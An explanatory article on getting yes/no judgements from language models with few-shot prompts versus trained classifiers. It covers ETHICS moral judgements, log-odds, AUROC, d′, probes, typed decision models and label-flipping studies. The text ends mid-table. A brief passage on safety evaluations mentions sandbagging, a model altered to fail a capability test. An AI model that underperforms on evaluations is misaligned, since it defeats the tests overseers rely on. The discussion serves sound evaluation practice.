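# Few-shot prompting for yes/no judgements from language models, compared with trained classifiers

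## Prompted judgements, trained classifiers and what is at issue between them

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list, which in the simplest case is just yes and no. Spam filters classify email, and political scientists classify newspaper articles to count protests. The two common ways to automate the task are to put the question in words to a large language model, or to train a smaller model on thousands of cases that people have already labelled. The smaller trained model has often done better, even though the language model is usually far larger and trained on far more text.

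*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of questions about everyday morality. One part consists of short cases in which a narrator describes an act in a sentence or two, some as simple as "I kicked my dog". The model has to make a yes/no moral judgement by predicting whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. Online workers wrote the cases in pairs, one describing a clearly wrong act and the other an act that was not clearly wrong. Five other workers then relabelled each case, and the team kept only those on which at least four agreed.

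A user can prompt a language model for a label by writing out ten such acts with their labels and adding a new act without one. The model then supplies the label as the next word. Training a classifier instead involves adjusting a model such as BERT until its outputs match the labels on thousands of cases. ETHICS provides 13,910 labelled cases for commonsense moral judgements, including both the short acts and longer stories from the web forum Reddit. In 2020 the best model trained on these cases got about 90% of the ordinary test cases right, compared with 73% for the prompted language model GPT-3.

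### A label from a prompt

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for", and divides the rest among other words. The units it predicts are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The German word *Trägheit*, for example, takes three tokens.

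A language model can classify an act by completing a prompt that describes it and ends with "Was this wrong? Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its judgement is whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable. If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.3, the judgement is yes. The logarithm of their ratio, here ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69, is the answer log-odds. It is positive when "yes" is more probable and negative when "no" is, so the ordinary threshold for a yes is zero, though it can be changed.

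The labelled examples in the prompt do not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, only the context and the network's activations change. Any improvement made this way is usually called in-context learning.

The practice became common in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model on over two dozen datasets, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as fit in its 2,048-token context window. GPT-3 came close to or beat models trained for the purpose on some tasks, and fell well short on others.

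### A label from a trained classifier

BERT and similar models are encoders, which read a whole text at once and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. They are first trained to guess masked-out words, which does not teach them what "wrong" means in ETHICS. Fine-tuning then trains them further on labelled cases, adjusting their weights so that their output matches the labels.

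Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, with a new set for each task. They also warned that a model may score well by picking up accidental features of its training data. The advantage of fine-tuning is that a small model can be accurate. The larger version of BERT, an encoder, has around 300 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than GPT-3. Developers can also fine-tune a large language model on the same labels.

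Probing is intermediate between prompting and fine-tuning. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) briefly explains for non-specialists how language models work. A model passes the prompt through several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every token position. The state at a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the last position's state after the final layer. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled cases to predict the label from any of these states, which researchers can record. It leaves the language model unchanged and does not use the model's own answer.

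### Accuracy, F1, AUROC and d′

Accuracy is the share of cases with the right label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. For example, if 90 acts in 100 are wrong, a model that answers "yes, wrong" to everything scores 90%. Many papers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which is 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true yes cases that it finds.

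Neither accuracy nor F1 uses the log-odds behind the answers. For example, a model might be asked whether each of eight acts is wrong, when four are wrong and four are harmless. Suppose its log-odds for "yes" are 3.1, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 on the wrong acts, and 1.9, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.7 on the harmless ones. All eight are above zero, so the model answers yes every time. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing would average. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67 even though the answers don't separate wrong acts from harmless ones. The log-odds do separate them, because every wrong act scores higher than every harmless one. With a threshold of 2.1 instead of 0, the model would get all eight right.

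The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the model orders all sixteen such pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones.

The other measure of ranking, d′ (read "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human observers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models with the standard formulas:

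d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

H is the hit rate, the share of true yes cases that get a yes. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of true no cases that get one. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the two kinds of case lie on the model's internal scale. The criterion, c, measures where the threshold sits between them, and a positive value means a bias towards answering no. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

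In the eight-act example, d′ cannot be computed directly from the yes/no answers, because hits and false alarms are both 100% and z of 100% is infinite. The usual remedy adds half a case to each count and one to each total, which makes both rates 0.9 and gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28. Like accuracy, this d′ does not reflect the perfect ranking. Laubrock instead computes d′ from the log-odds, as √2 × z(AUROC), and caps AUROC at 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the number of cases in the smaller class. The cap is lower for small samples because a perfect ranking of very few cases is weak evidence. The maximum d′ is about 1.63 with four acts in each class and 3.64 with a hundred.

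Real models behave like the one in the example, or nearly so. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, but its log-odds ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Models with opposite biases can also get similar scores. On a benchmark of when to use a software tool, Dong and colleagues found two models with balanced accuracies (the average over the two classes) of 0.65 and 0.64. The two models told the two kinds of case apart about equally well, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

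### Four readings of a poor score

Suppose a language model reads ten labelled acts, judges a few thousand more, and scores little better than chance. The simplest explanation is that it lacks the ability. In that case, nothing it computes while reading an act distinguishes wrong acts from harmless ones, and rewording the prompt will not help.

Or it has the ability and the threshold is in the wrong place, as with the eight acts.

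The model may also encode the distinction in its layers without the answer reflecting it. Laubrock describes a judgement as passing through two lenses. The first encodes the features of the text in an internal state, and the second reads that state out into an answer. A fault in the second lens differs from a misplaced threshold because it makes the log-odds themselves rank the cases badly. They can even rank the cases in reverse, which a general bias towards yes or no cannot cause.

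The last possibility is that the question is at fault because it leaves out the annotation convention, a rule that the human labellers followed but that the label's name does not state. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that political scientists and computational linguists use to label events as protests. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by the protesters. Another counts riots, and a third has no minimum size and includes protests held online. The correct label for "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" therefore differs between datasets, and a prompt that gives only the word "protest" does not specify which label is wanted. ETHICS also has conventions. It treats "I broke into a building" as wrong, although the narrator might be a firefighter, because its cases assume ordinary circumstances.

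Writing the definition into the prompt does not guarantee that the model will apply it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled the definitions in a codebook for reports of American protests, so that each definition was paired with the wrong label name. The language model Mistral-7B gave the label that fitted the supplied definition in 11% of cases and the dataset's original label in 56%. When names, definitions and examples agree, as they normally do, accuracy cannot show which of them the model is following.

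These explanations predict different measurements. Villuri and colleagues worked out what to expect if the model lacks the ability, if its threshold is misplaced, and if it has the ability but its answer does not reflect it. The bottom row of the table adds predictions for unexplained labels.

| Explanation | Ranking by answer log-odds | Probe trained on the labels | What should raise the score |
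|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing short of teaching the task |
| The threshold is wrong | Good | Good | Moving one number |
| The ability does not reach the answer | Near chance, or reversed | Good | Access to the internal states, or training that changes the readout |
| The prompt does not say what the labels mean | Anywhere from good to poor, depending on how far the model's idea of the label differs from the labellers' | Often good | A fuller definition, or examples that show the convention |

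A model can have several of the faults in the table at once. In the case of the 1,200 conclusions, a probe reached 0.964, somewhat above the log-odds, so the threshold was probably not the only problem. A high probe score also fits either of the last two rows, because the probe learns from labels, thousands of them in some studies, and may pick up the labellers' convention, while the prompted model has seen only a handful of examples. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with four-shot answers on which capabilities a user's request calls for, and acknowledges this difference in access. It treats the gap as specific to those test conditions, since another prompt or more training might have brought out the same labels.

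### Why an evaluator needs to know which it is

Even someone who only wants the labels needs to know why they are wrong, because the remedy depends on the cause. A small labelled sample, or sometimes just knowledge of how common each label is, is enough to correct a wrong threshold. If the model lacks the ability to make the judgement, the task may require a different model or months of annotation. If the labels were never properly defined, a better model can make matters worse by producing convincing counts of the wrong thing. Halterman and Keith show in simulations that neither higher accuracy nor the usual statistical corrections remove the resulting bias.

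The stakes are higher when evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) points out that a successful prompt shows the ability exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because another prompt might have succeeded. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean finding such a prompt, or fine-tuning the model until the ability shows. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which changing the elicitation mattered much more on some tasks than changing the model version.

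A developer that takes a low score to mean a model lacks an ability may release the model without the safeguards it needs, and someone else may then discover the technique that brings the ability out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives this as a reason to test models with roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. Another reason is that somebody may have altered the model to fail the test, which is one form of sandbagging. How much effort is enough remains an open question, since some further improvement is always possible.

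## How a ten-shot yes/no prompt is built and read

A ten-shot prompt consists of a question, ten labelled cases and one new, unlabelled case. It takes a few minutes to write, but the score can change with the wording, the choice and order of the cases, and the method of turning the model's output into a yes or a no.

### Writing the prompt

The question should define the judgement as the labellers understood it and state which words count as answers. For the short acts in ETHICS, a prompt that asks only "Is this wrong?" leaves out the conditions that the act must be clearly wrong and the circumstances ordinary. It also helps to ask for one judgement at a time. The *Introduction* from TypeSafe AI, a company that sells a model for such questions, advises splitting any question that weighs several independent factors and combining the answers in code. Even trivial differences in wording can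 matter. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) cites earlier work in which prompts that differed by a single comma performed differently.

The ten examples come from labelled data that is not used in the test. If a test item also appears in the prompt, the model can copy its label. Near-copies are a risk too, so if one act of an ETHICS pair is in the prompt, the other should be left out of the test.

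Experimenters usually take five examples of each label. A random draw of ten from a balanced pool gives that split only about a quarter of the time. If only 5% of cases are positive, 60% of random draws contain no positive case. Perez and colleagues drew their examples at random but made sure each label appeared at least once. Some researchers also prefer clear cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff used language models to rate how toxic or how positive sentences were. They set aside 79 toxicity and 99 sentiment sentences as a source of examples, and favoured those on which human raters largely agreed. Clear cases are less likely to be mislabelled, but the model learns little from them about how the labellers decided borderline cases.

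Ten examples can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the order alone can change the model's answers. The simplest policy is to shuffle the examples once, record the order and use it for every test item. The new case goes last, in the same format as the examples, and the prompt ends where its label would be.

Here is a complete prompt of this kind, with invented acts in the style of ETHICS:

```
For each act, answer yes if the narrator clearly should not have
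done it, and no otherwise. Assume ordinary circumstances.

Act: I emptied the tip jar into my bag when nobody was looking. Wrong: yes
Act: I watered my neighbour's tomatoes while she was away. Wrong: no
Act: I let my son stay up to finish his book. Wrong: no
Act: I handed my drunk friend his car keys. Wrong: yes
Act: I sent the soup back because it was cold. Wrong: no
Act: I told the new tenant the heating worked, though it didn't. Wrong: yes
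Act: I threw stones at the ducks to see them scatter. Wrong: yes
Act: I turned down a second date by text message. Wrong: no
Act: I signed off the brakes without looking at them. Wrong: yes
Act: I sold my old bicycle to a man from the next town. Wrong: no
Act: I read my sister's diary while she was at work. Wrong:
```

The last line ends at the colon, with no space after it, because in most language models the token for a word includes the space before it. A base model will usually continue the pattern. A post-trained model receives the same text as a user's message, normally with an added instruction to reply with one word.

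### Reading the answer from token probabilities

Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can see the probability of every possible next token, and some commercial APIs report the most probable ones. A single pass through the model is then enough. Suppose the probabilities after the final "Wrong:" are these:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " yes" | 0.30 |
| " Yes" | 0.18 |
| " no" | 0.31 |
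| " No" | 0.01 |
| all other tokens together | 0.20 |

Capital letters and leading spaces produce different tokens with the same meaning, so a program should add up the probabilities of all spellings of each answer. Here P(yes) = 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 and P(no) = 0.31 + 0.01 = 0.32, so yes is the more probable answer. A program that let the model write its most probable token would record a no, because that token is " no", at 0.31.

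The two sums add up to the answer mass, 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. Dividing P(yes) by the answer mass gives a normalised P(yes) of 0.60. The answer log-odds are ln(0.48/0.32) ≈ 0.41, which is above zero, so the judgement is yes. Normalising does not change the log-odds, because it divides both probabilities by the same number.

An answer mass of 0.80 is a reason for caution, because the missing 0.20 is larger than the gap of 0.16 between yes and no. That 0.20 went to other tokens, which might begin replies such as "It depends" or "Not really". If all those replies amounted to a no, the total for no would be 0.52 and the judgement would change to no. When the answer mass is much lower, the log-odds compare two answers that the model would rarely give, and it is better to repair the prompt.

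A clear instruction usually keeps nearly all of the model's probability on the answer tokens. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, put questions from 37 datasets to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave every option a single-token code, such as "Yes" or "No", and told the model to reply with only the code. The median answer mass, which is the total probability on those codes, was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, and the mass was at least 0.93 on 99% of questions. At 0.93, the probability on other tokens could change the judgement only if the probabilities of yes and no were within 0.07 of each other. A high answer mass is evidence only that the model kept to the format, because a model that answers yes to every question can also have an answer mass of 1.

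Single-token codes also prevent differences in answer length from affecting the scores. The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one with the same meaning.

### Reading the answer from text alone

Many APIs return only text, so a program has to find the answer in it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for example, asked their models for a small structured record containing "true" or "false" and accepted any capitalisation. The program also needs a rule for refusals and replies such as "it depends". Excluding them may remove the hardest items from the test, while counting them as errors mixes up formatting failures with bad judgements. Whichever rule they use, experimenters should report the number of such replies.

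Parsing the model's written answer gives a yes/no label but no score. The labels give one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, but without scores there is no AUROC and no way to adjust the threshold. In the earlier example of the eight acts, the parsed labels would not have shown the perfect ranking.

Repeated sampling recovers some of this information. At a temperature of 1, where the model draws each token according to its probabilities, 100 runs of the diary prompt would give about 48 yeses, 32 noes and 20 other replies. The share of yes among the 80 usable answers would be about 0.60, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/80) ≈ 0.055. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most probable token every time, so repeated runs add almost no information.

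Sampling works worst for confident answers. A model with a P(yes) of 0.97 will give twenty yeses in a row more than half the time, and one with a P(yes) of 0.9999 will nearly always do so. Their log-odds are far apart, at 3.5 and 9.2, but twenty samples will often fail to distinguish them. Sampling is still useful for models that write out their reasoning before answering. That reasoning may nearly determine the answer, so the token probabilities from one run can hide how much the answer varies between runs.

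### Typed decision models

Since September 2026, developers have also been able to buy the probabilities directly. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced TypeSafe AI's Jev, which returns "typed probabilistic decisions" and writes no text. Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft now offer similar models. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option from a single forward pass.

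A request to Jev contains a "state", the text or record being asked about, and one or more typed questions about it. A question can ask for a choice among up to 255 options, a position on a scale of two to ten levels, or a yes or no. TypeSafe AI calls the yes/no type "Noul", short for Bernoulli (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). In an example from Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), the state was a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. The model answers each question separately, and the usual threshold for a yes is 0.5.

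Most of these models are ordinary language models with further training (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). Perplexity Decider, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with its text-output component replaced by one that outputs decisions. TypeSafe AI has not published Jev's size, architecture or training data. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) points out that researchers were already reading label probabilities from language models in 2021, and that the new part is an API that supplies these probabilities without any training by the user. *What Can't Jev Decide?* includes five plain Qwen models among its decision models and reads their answers from the scores of the option letters.

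These requests can also include labelled examples. In some of their questions, Šuppa and Kopčan gave Jev eight labelled cases similar to the new one. Deußer and colleagues gave it none, so their results for Jev are zero-shot and not directly comparable with those from a ten-shot prompt. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) takes the probabilities of decision models from their interfaces and those of general models from normalised token probabilities, and notes that how the answer is read may itself influence the result.

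A typed model's probabilities always add up to one over the permitted options, so the user has no answer mass to check, and the numbers for an ill-posed question look like those for any other. In the diary example, a typed interface to the same model could return 0.60 without showing that a fifth of the probability had gone outside the permitted options.

Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which does the most harm near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70. Jev returns anything above 0.995 as 1.00, for which the log-odds are infinite. When the positive label is rare, many cases may come back as 0.00, and the user can no longer rank them. Rounding may also produce exact ties at 0.50. Lukassen and colleagues, who had typed models choose the better of two answers, treated an even split as no verdict and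 left out those few cases.

Šuppa and Kopčan found that rounding made conformal prediction useless in one case. This method uses labelled calibration cases to turn a model's probabilities into a short list of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, here 99%. On a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, Jev's top answer was right 92.6% of the time, but on 1.8% of the calibration cases it gave the right answer a rounded probability of zero. To reach 99%, the method had to include answers with zero probability, so every list contained every possible answer. With Microsoft's model, which does not round to two decimals, the method narrowed 84.9% of the requests to a single answer.

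The model's output can also change between identical calls. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, nearly all of them where the model's confidence was low. Reproducing a result therefore requires the recorded responses as well as the prompt.

### Labels that do not appear in the prompt

The diary prompt shows ten labels, but a published "ten-shot" score may depend on many more. For example, a researcher might write twelve versions of the question, test each on another 1,000 labelled cases and report the score of the most accurate version. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning. In what they call true few-shot learning, the given examples are the only labels available for any decision, including the choice of prompt. By this standard, Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 results were tuned, because the team had tried different phrasings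 and numbers of examples on validation data.

Perez and colleagues measured how much the extra labels helped. They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on a benchmark of factual statements for the model to complete, such as a person's place of birth. The benchmark had 41 kinds of fact, with about twelve candidate prompts for each, and the team gave the models five examples at a time. To choose a prompt without further labels, they used cross-validation. They left out each example in turn, put the other four in the prompt and recorded the probability the model gave the correct answer for the one left out. They also tried a variant in which the model predicts each example from only the ones before it.

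Prompts chosen in these ways were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the prompt that did best on held-out data. They recovered only 20 to 40% of the difference between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, cross-validation had about a 56% chance of beating a prompt picked at random. Using more examples, up to 40, did not clearly help. The pattern was similar on three classification tasks, including one that asks whether one sentence follows from another, though each task had only three or four candidate prompts. Part of the best prompt's lead is probably luck, because it was selected and scored on the same held-out data. Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* estimated that typical published results on the factual benchmark were 3 to 5 points higher than true few-shot learning would give.

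So few examples are a poor guide to which prompt is better. If a prompt is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on ten cases has a standard error of about 13 points, which is larger than most differences between sensible prompts. Perez and colleagues scored the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers, which avoids ties, but a score from five examples is still unreliable.

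Perez and colleagues recommend counting every label that influenced any choice, and reporting all the prompts considered. A prompt chosen with 1,000 labels should then be compared with a classifier trained on those 1,000 labels plus the ten in the prompt. Without this rule, a comparison can make prompting seem to need far fewer labels than it does. Some recent work follows the rule. Šuppa and Kopčan ran an automatic search for better questions and reported that it used between 876 and 1,500 labels, including those used only to choose between candidates. Deußer and colleagues wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 cases from outside the test set and made no changes after that.

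Choosing a prompt on the test items is worse, because it also inflates the score. Suppose twelve prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. On 200 test items, the highest score among them will be about 84.6% on average. In practice, prompts tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

### Sampling error and repeated example sets

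A score on 200 test items is imprecise even if the experimenter fixed the prompt in advance. The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% accuracy on 200 items this is 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two points would require more than 1,500 items.

Testing two methods on the same items gives a more precise comparison than these intervals suggest. Suppose a trained classifier gets 80% right and a prompted model 75%. If each were tested on a separate set of 200 items, the difference would be 5 points, give or take 8. If both were tested on the same 200 items, the difference would depend only on the items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If the classifier alone is right on 14 items and the prompted model alone on 4, the margin of error falls to about 4 points,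 and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

None of this accounts for which ten examples happened to be drawn. A second set, just as reasonable, may give a noticeably different score, and adding test items will not reveal that. Repeating the whole test with several randomly drawn sets will, as Perez and colleagues did with five. Suppose five sets produce accuracies of 72, 77, 80, 81 and 85% on the same items. The mean is 79%, but a test with only one of these sets could have given anything from 72 to 85%. The standard error of the mean is about 2.2 points, and its 95% interval is about 6 points either way. That interval describes how the prompt would do with other examples on these same test items, and does not include the uncertainty from having only 200 items.

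### How much the design matters in current models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested the effect of such choices on ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Each model received a difficult exam question, an answer and the verified solution, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers tested each model with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 designs, and ran each design on 600 answers. The shortest prompt contained no examples, the middle one had four, and the longest had fourteen.

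Accuracy varied little across designs, averaging 96.5% and ranging from 92.7% to 98.3%. It changed by an average of 0.4 percentage points when only the level of detail changed, and by 1.2 when only the model changed. Reasoning effort made no significant difference.

The kind of error varied much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a model's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. At the average accuracy, a model makes 21 errors in 600, so it would accept about 17 wrong answers with the shortest prompt and about 11 with the longest. The remaining errors would be rejections of correct answers. Switching models could change leniency by up to 56.1 points.

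The longest prompt may have made the models stricter because it changed the question. It included a rule, absent from the shortest prompt, to reject an answer if its reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. It also added worked examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the experiment doesn't show which addition had this effect.

The high accuracies are weak evidence of how robust a prompt for moral judgements would be. The models were given the verified solution, so much of the task was checking whether two answers matched. The researchers also took the majority verdict of the 60 designs as the correct label wherever at least 90% of them agreed, as they did on 553 of the 600 answers. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of these, so every design was counted as correct by definition. On the other 47 answers, which the researchers labelled by hand, two designs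 that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

The same study's rating tasks, where people supplied the labels, suggest that design matters more when the judgement is subjective. Changing one design choice shifted the average rating by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in 3% of comparisons for the positive or negative tone of a sentence, and in 28% for toxicity, on which the human raters agreed less.

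## What the examples in the prompt tell the model

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated four things that a model can learn from the examples in a prompt. In the diary prompt, the ten acts show the format ("Wrong:" and a single word after each act), the set of labels ("yes" and "no" in lower case), the kind of text to expect (short first-person accounts of everyday behaviour), and the rule that links an act to its label. Only the rule depends on the labels being correct, and a model cannot learn much of it from ten labels.

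### The limit on what ten labels convey

Ten yes/no labels can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns, so they carry at most ten bits. That is enough to pick one rule out of 1,024 equally likely ones, provided that each label eliminates half of the remaining rules. The first label would leave 512 rules, the second 256, and the tenth just one.

The ten labels in a real prompt carry less than ten bits. Usually each label appears five times, which allows only 252 possible orderings, or just under eight bits. If the examples are instead drawn at random and 5% of cases are positive, each label carries 0.29 bits on average, and all ten carry about three. The label on an obvious case adds even less. If a model already gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 for emptying the tip jar, seeing that label adds only 0.04 bits.

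Ten labels are also too few to rule out many slightly wrong rules. A rule that disagrees with the labellers on one act in ten will fit all ten randomly drawn examples 35% of the time, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. With 100 examples, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. A classifier trained on the 13,910 labels in ETHICS has enough information to rule out rules that disagree with the labellers much less often than one act in ten.

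This count leaves out the information in the texts of the examples. For instance, labelling "handing a drunk friend his car keys" as "yes" shows the model that creating a risk counts as wrong even if nobody has been hurt yet. Choosing borderline acts carefully can make each label more informative.

Pretraining text includes a great deal about what people call wrong, so the examples mostly select among rules the model could already apply. Min and colleagues cite a theoretical account of in-context learning in which the model infers which familiar task the prompt contains. If that account is right, ten examples should work well when the labellers' rule is close to one the model already tends to apply, and badly when the labellers followed an unusual annotation convention.

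### Random and flipped labels

Min and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by replacing the correct labels with random ones. They used six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples. They evaluated each model in two ways, using the probability of the label given the text and the probability of the text given the label, and counted these as twelve models.

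Examples with correct labels usually beat no examples by a wide margin. Using random labels instead reduced that gain by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The paper concluded that correct labels are not required, and that most of the benefit comes from the format, the label set and the kind of text.

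There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. On a yes/no task, random labels are still right about half the time, and the wrong ones don't suggest a different rule, so the model can rely on the ordinary meaning of the label names. Several of the models also scored no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. When every label was wrong, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification.

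Flipping every label is a harder test, because the examples then follow a consistent rule that contradicts the label names. Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using six two-way tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly adopted the reversed rule. Small models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

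In one comparison, training a model to follow instructions made it less likely to follow flipped labels in the prompt's examples. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction training, never did worse than guessing. Instruction training doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 had also been through it and still followed flipped labels.

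Wei and colleagues then replaced the label names with "Foo" and "Bar", so that models could learn the rule only from the examples. This reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones, which lost little. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM scored around chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it.

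Later experiments mostly support the view that the labels matter, even in models that don't fully follow them. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) averaged results over 100 runs for each task and model. Flipping the labels usually made performance significantly worse when the model could do the task at all.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports a similar comparison on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy over eight datasets with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On the two sentiment datasets, flipped labels lowered its accuracy from above 90% to 47% and 48%. That is close to chance, so the examples had undone the usual meaning of the labels without establishing the opposite one. The paper also reports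 that models "override" the meaning of labels 0% of the time, but this figure is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

One dataset in that study fits the older result better. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the model scored 40.6% without examples. Correct examples raised this to 78.4%, and flipped ones still raised it to 71.6%. The examples seem to have helped mainly by making the task and the format clear. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a similar result on logic problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 71.0% right with no examples, 79.7% with eight intact ones and 80.1% with eight perturbed ones.

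Results still conflict on whether models can learn reversed labels from examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) asked models to answer "No" where "Yes" was right and vice versa, and found that prompting alone performed very poorly while fine-tuning did much better. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including two with just over a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on text-understanding tasks. A user who needs a label to mean something unusual should therefore test whether the chosen model follows the examples.

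### Labels that the examples leave out

Which labels appear in the examples matters much more than whether those labels are correct. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small base models eight example descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and asked for "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples described cats and were labelled "cat", the models named at most 12% of the dogs correctly. Qwen3-8B got 86% of the dogs right with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were "cat".

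The models appear to treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of answers. When Liu also labelled the examples with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave those words between 42 and 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. These are small models without assistant training. The effect was weaker in an instruction-trained Llama when Liu used its proper chat format, though an 18-point gap remained.

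The mix of labels matters a lot in a ten-shot prompt about a rare category. A random draw may well contain ten examples of "no", and a model that then never answers "yes" may still be able to recognise positive cases. Liu's models were 90 to 100% accurate on the animal task when given no examples.

### More examples

If labels carry so little information each, adding examples should help. In practice it helps some models, up to a point, and harms others.

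In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) gave five models zero to eight examples and asked them to sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1 score across the four topics.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
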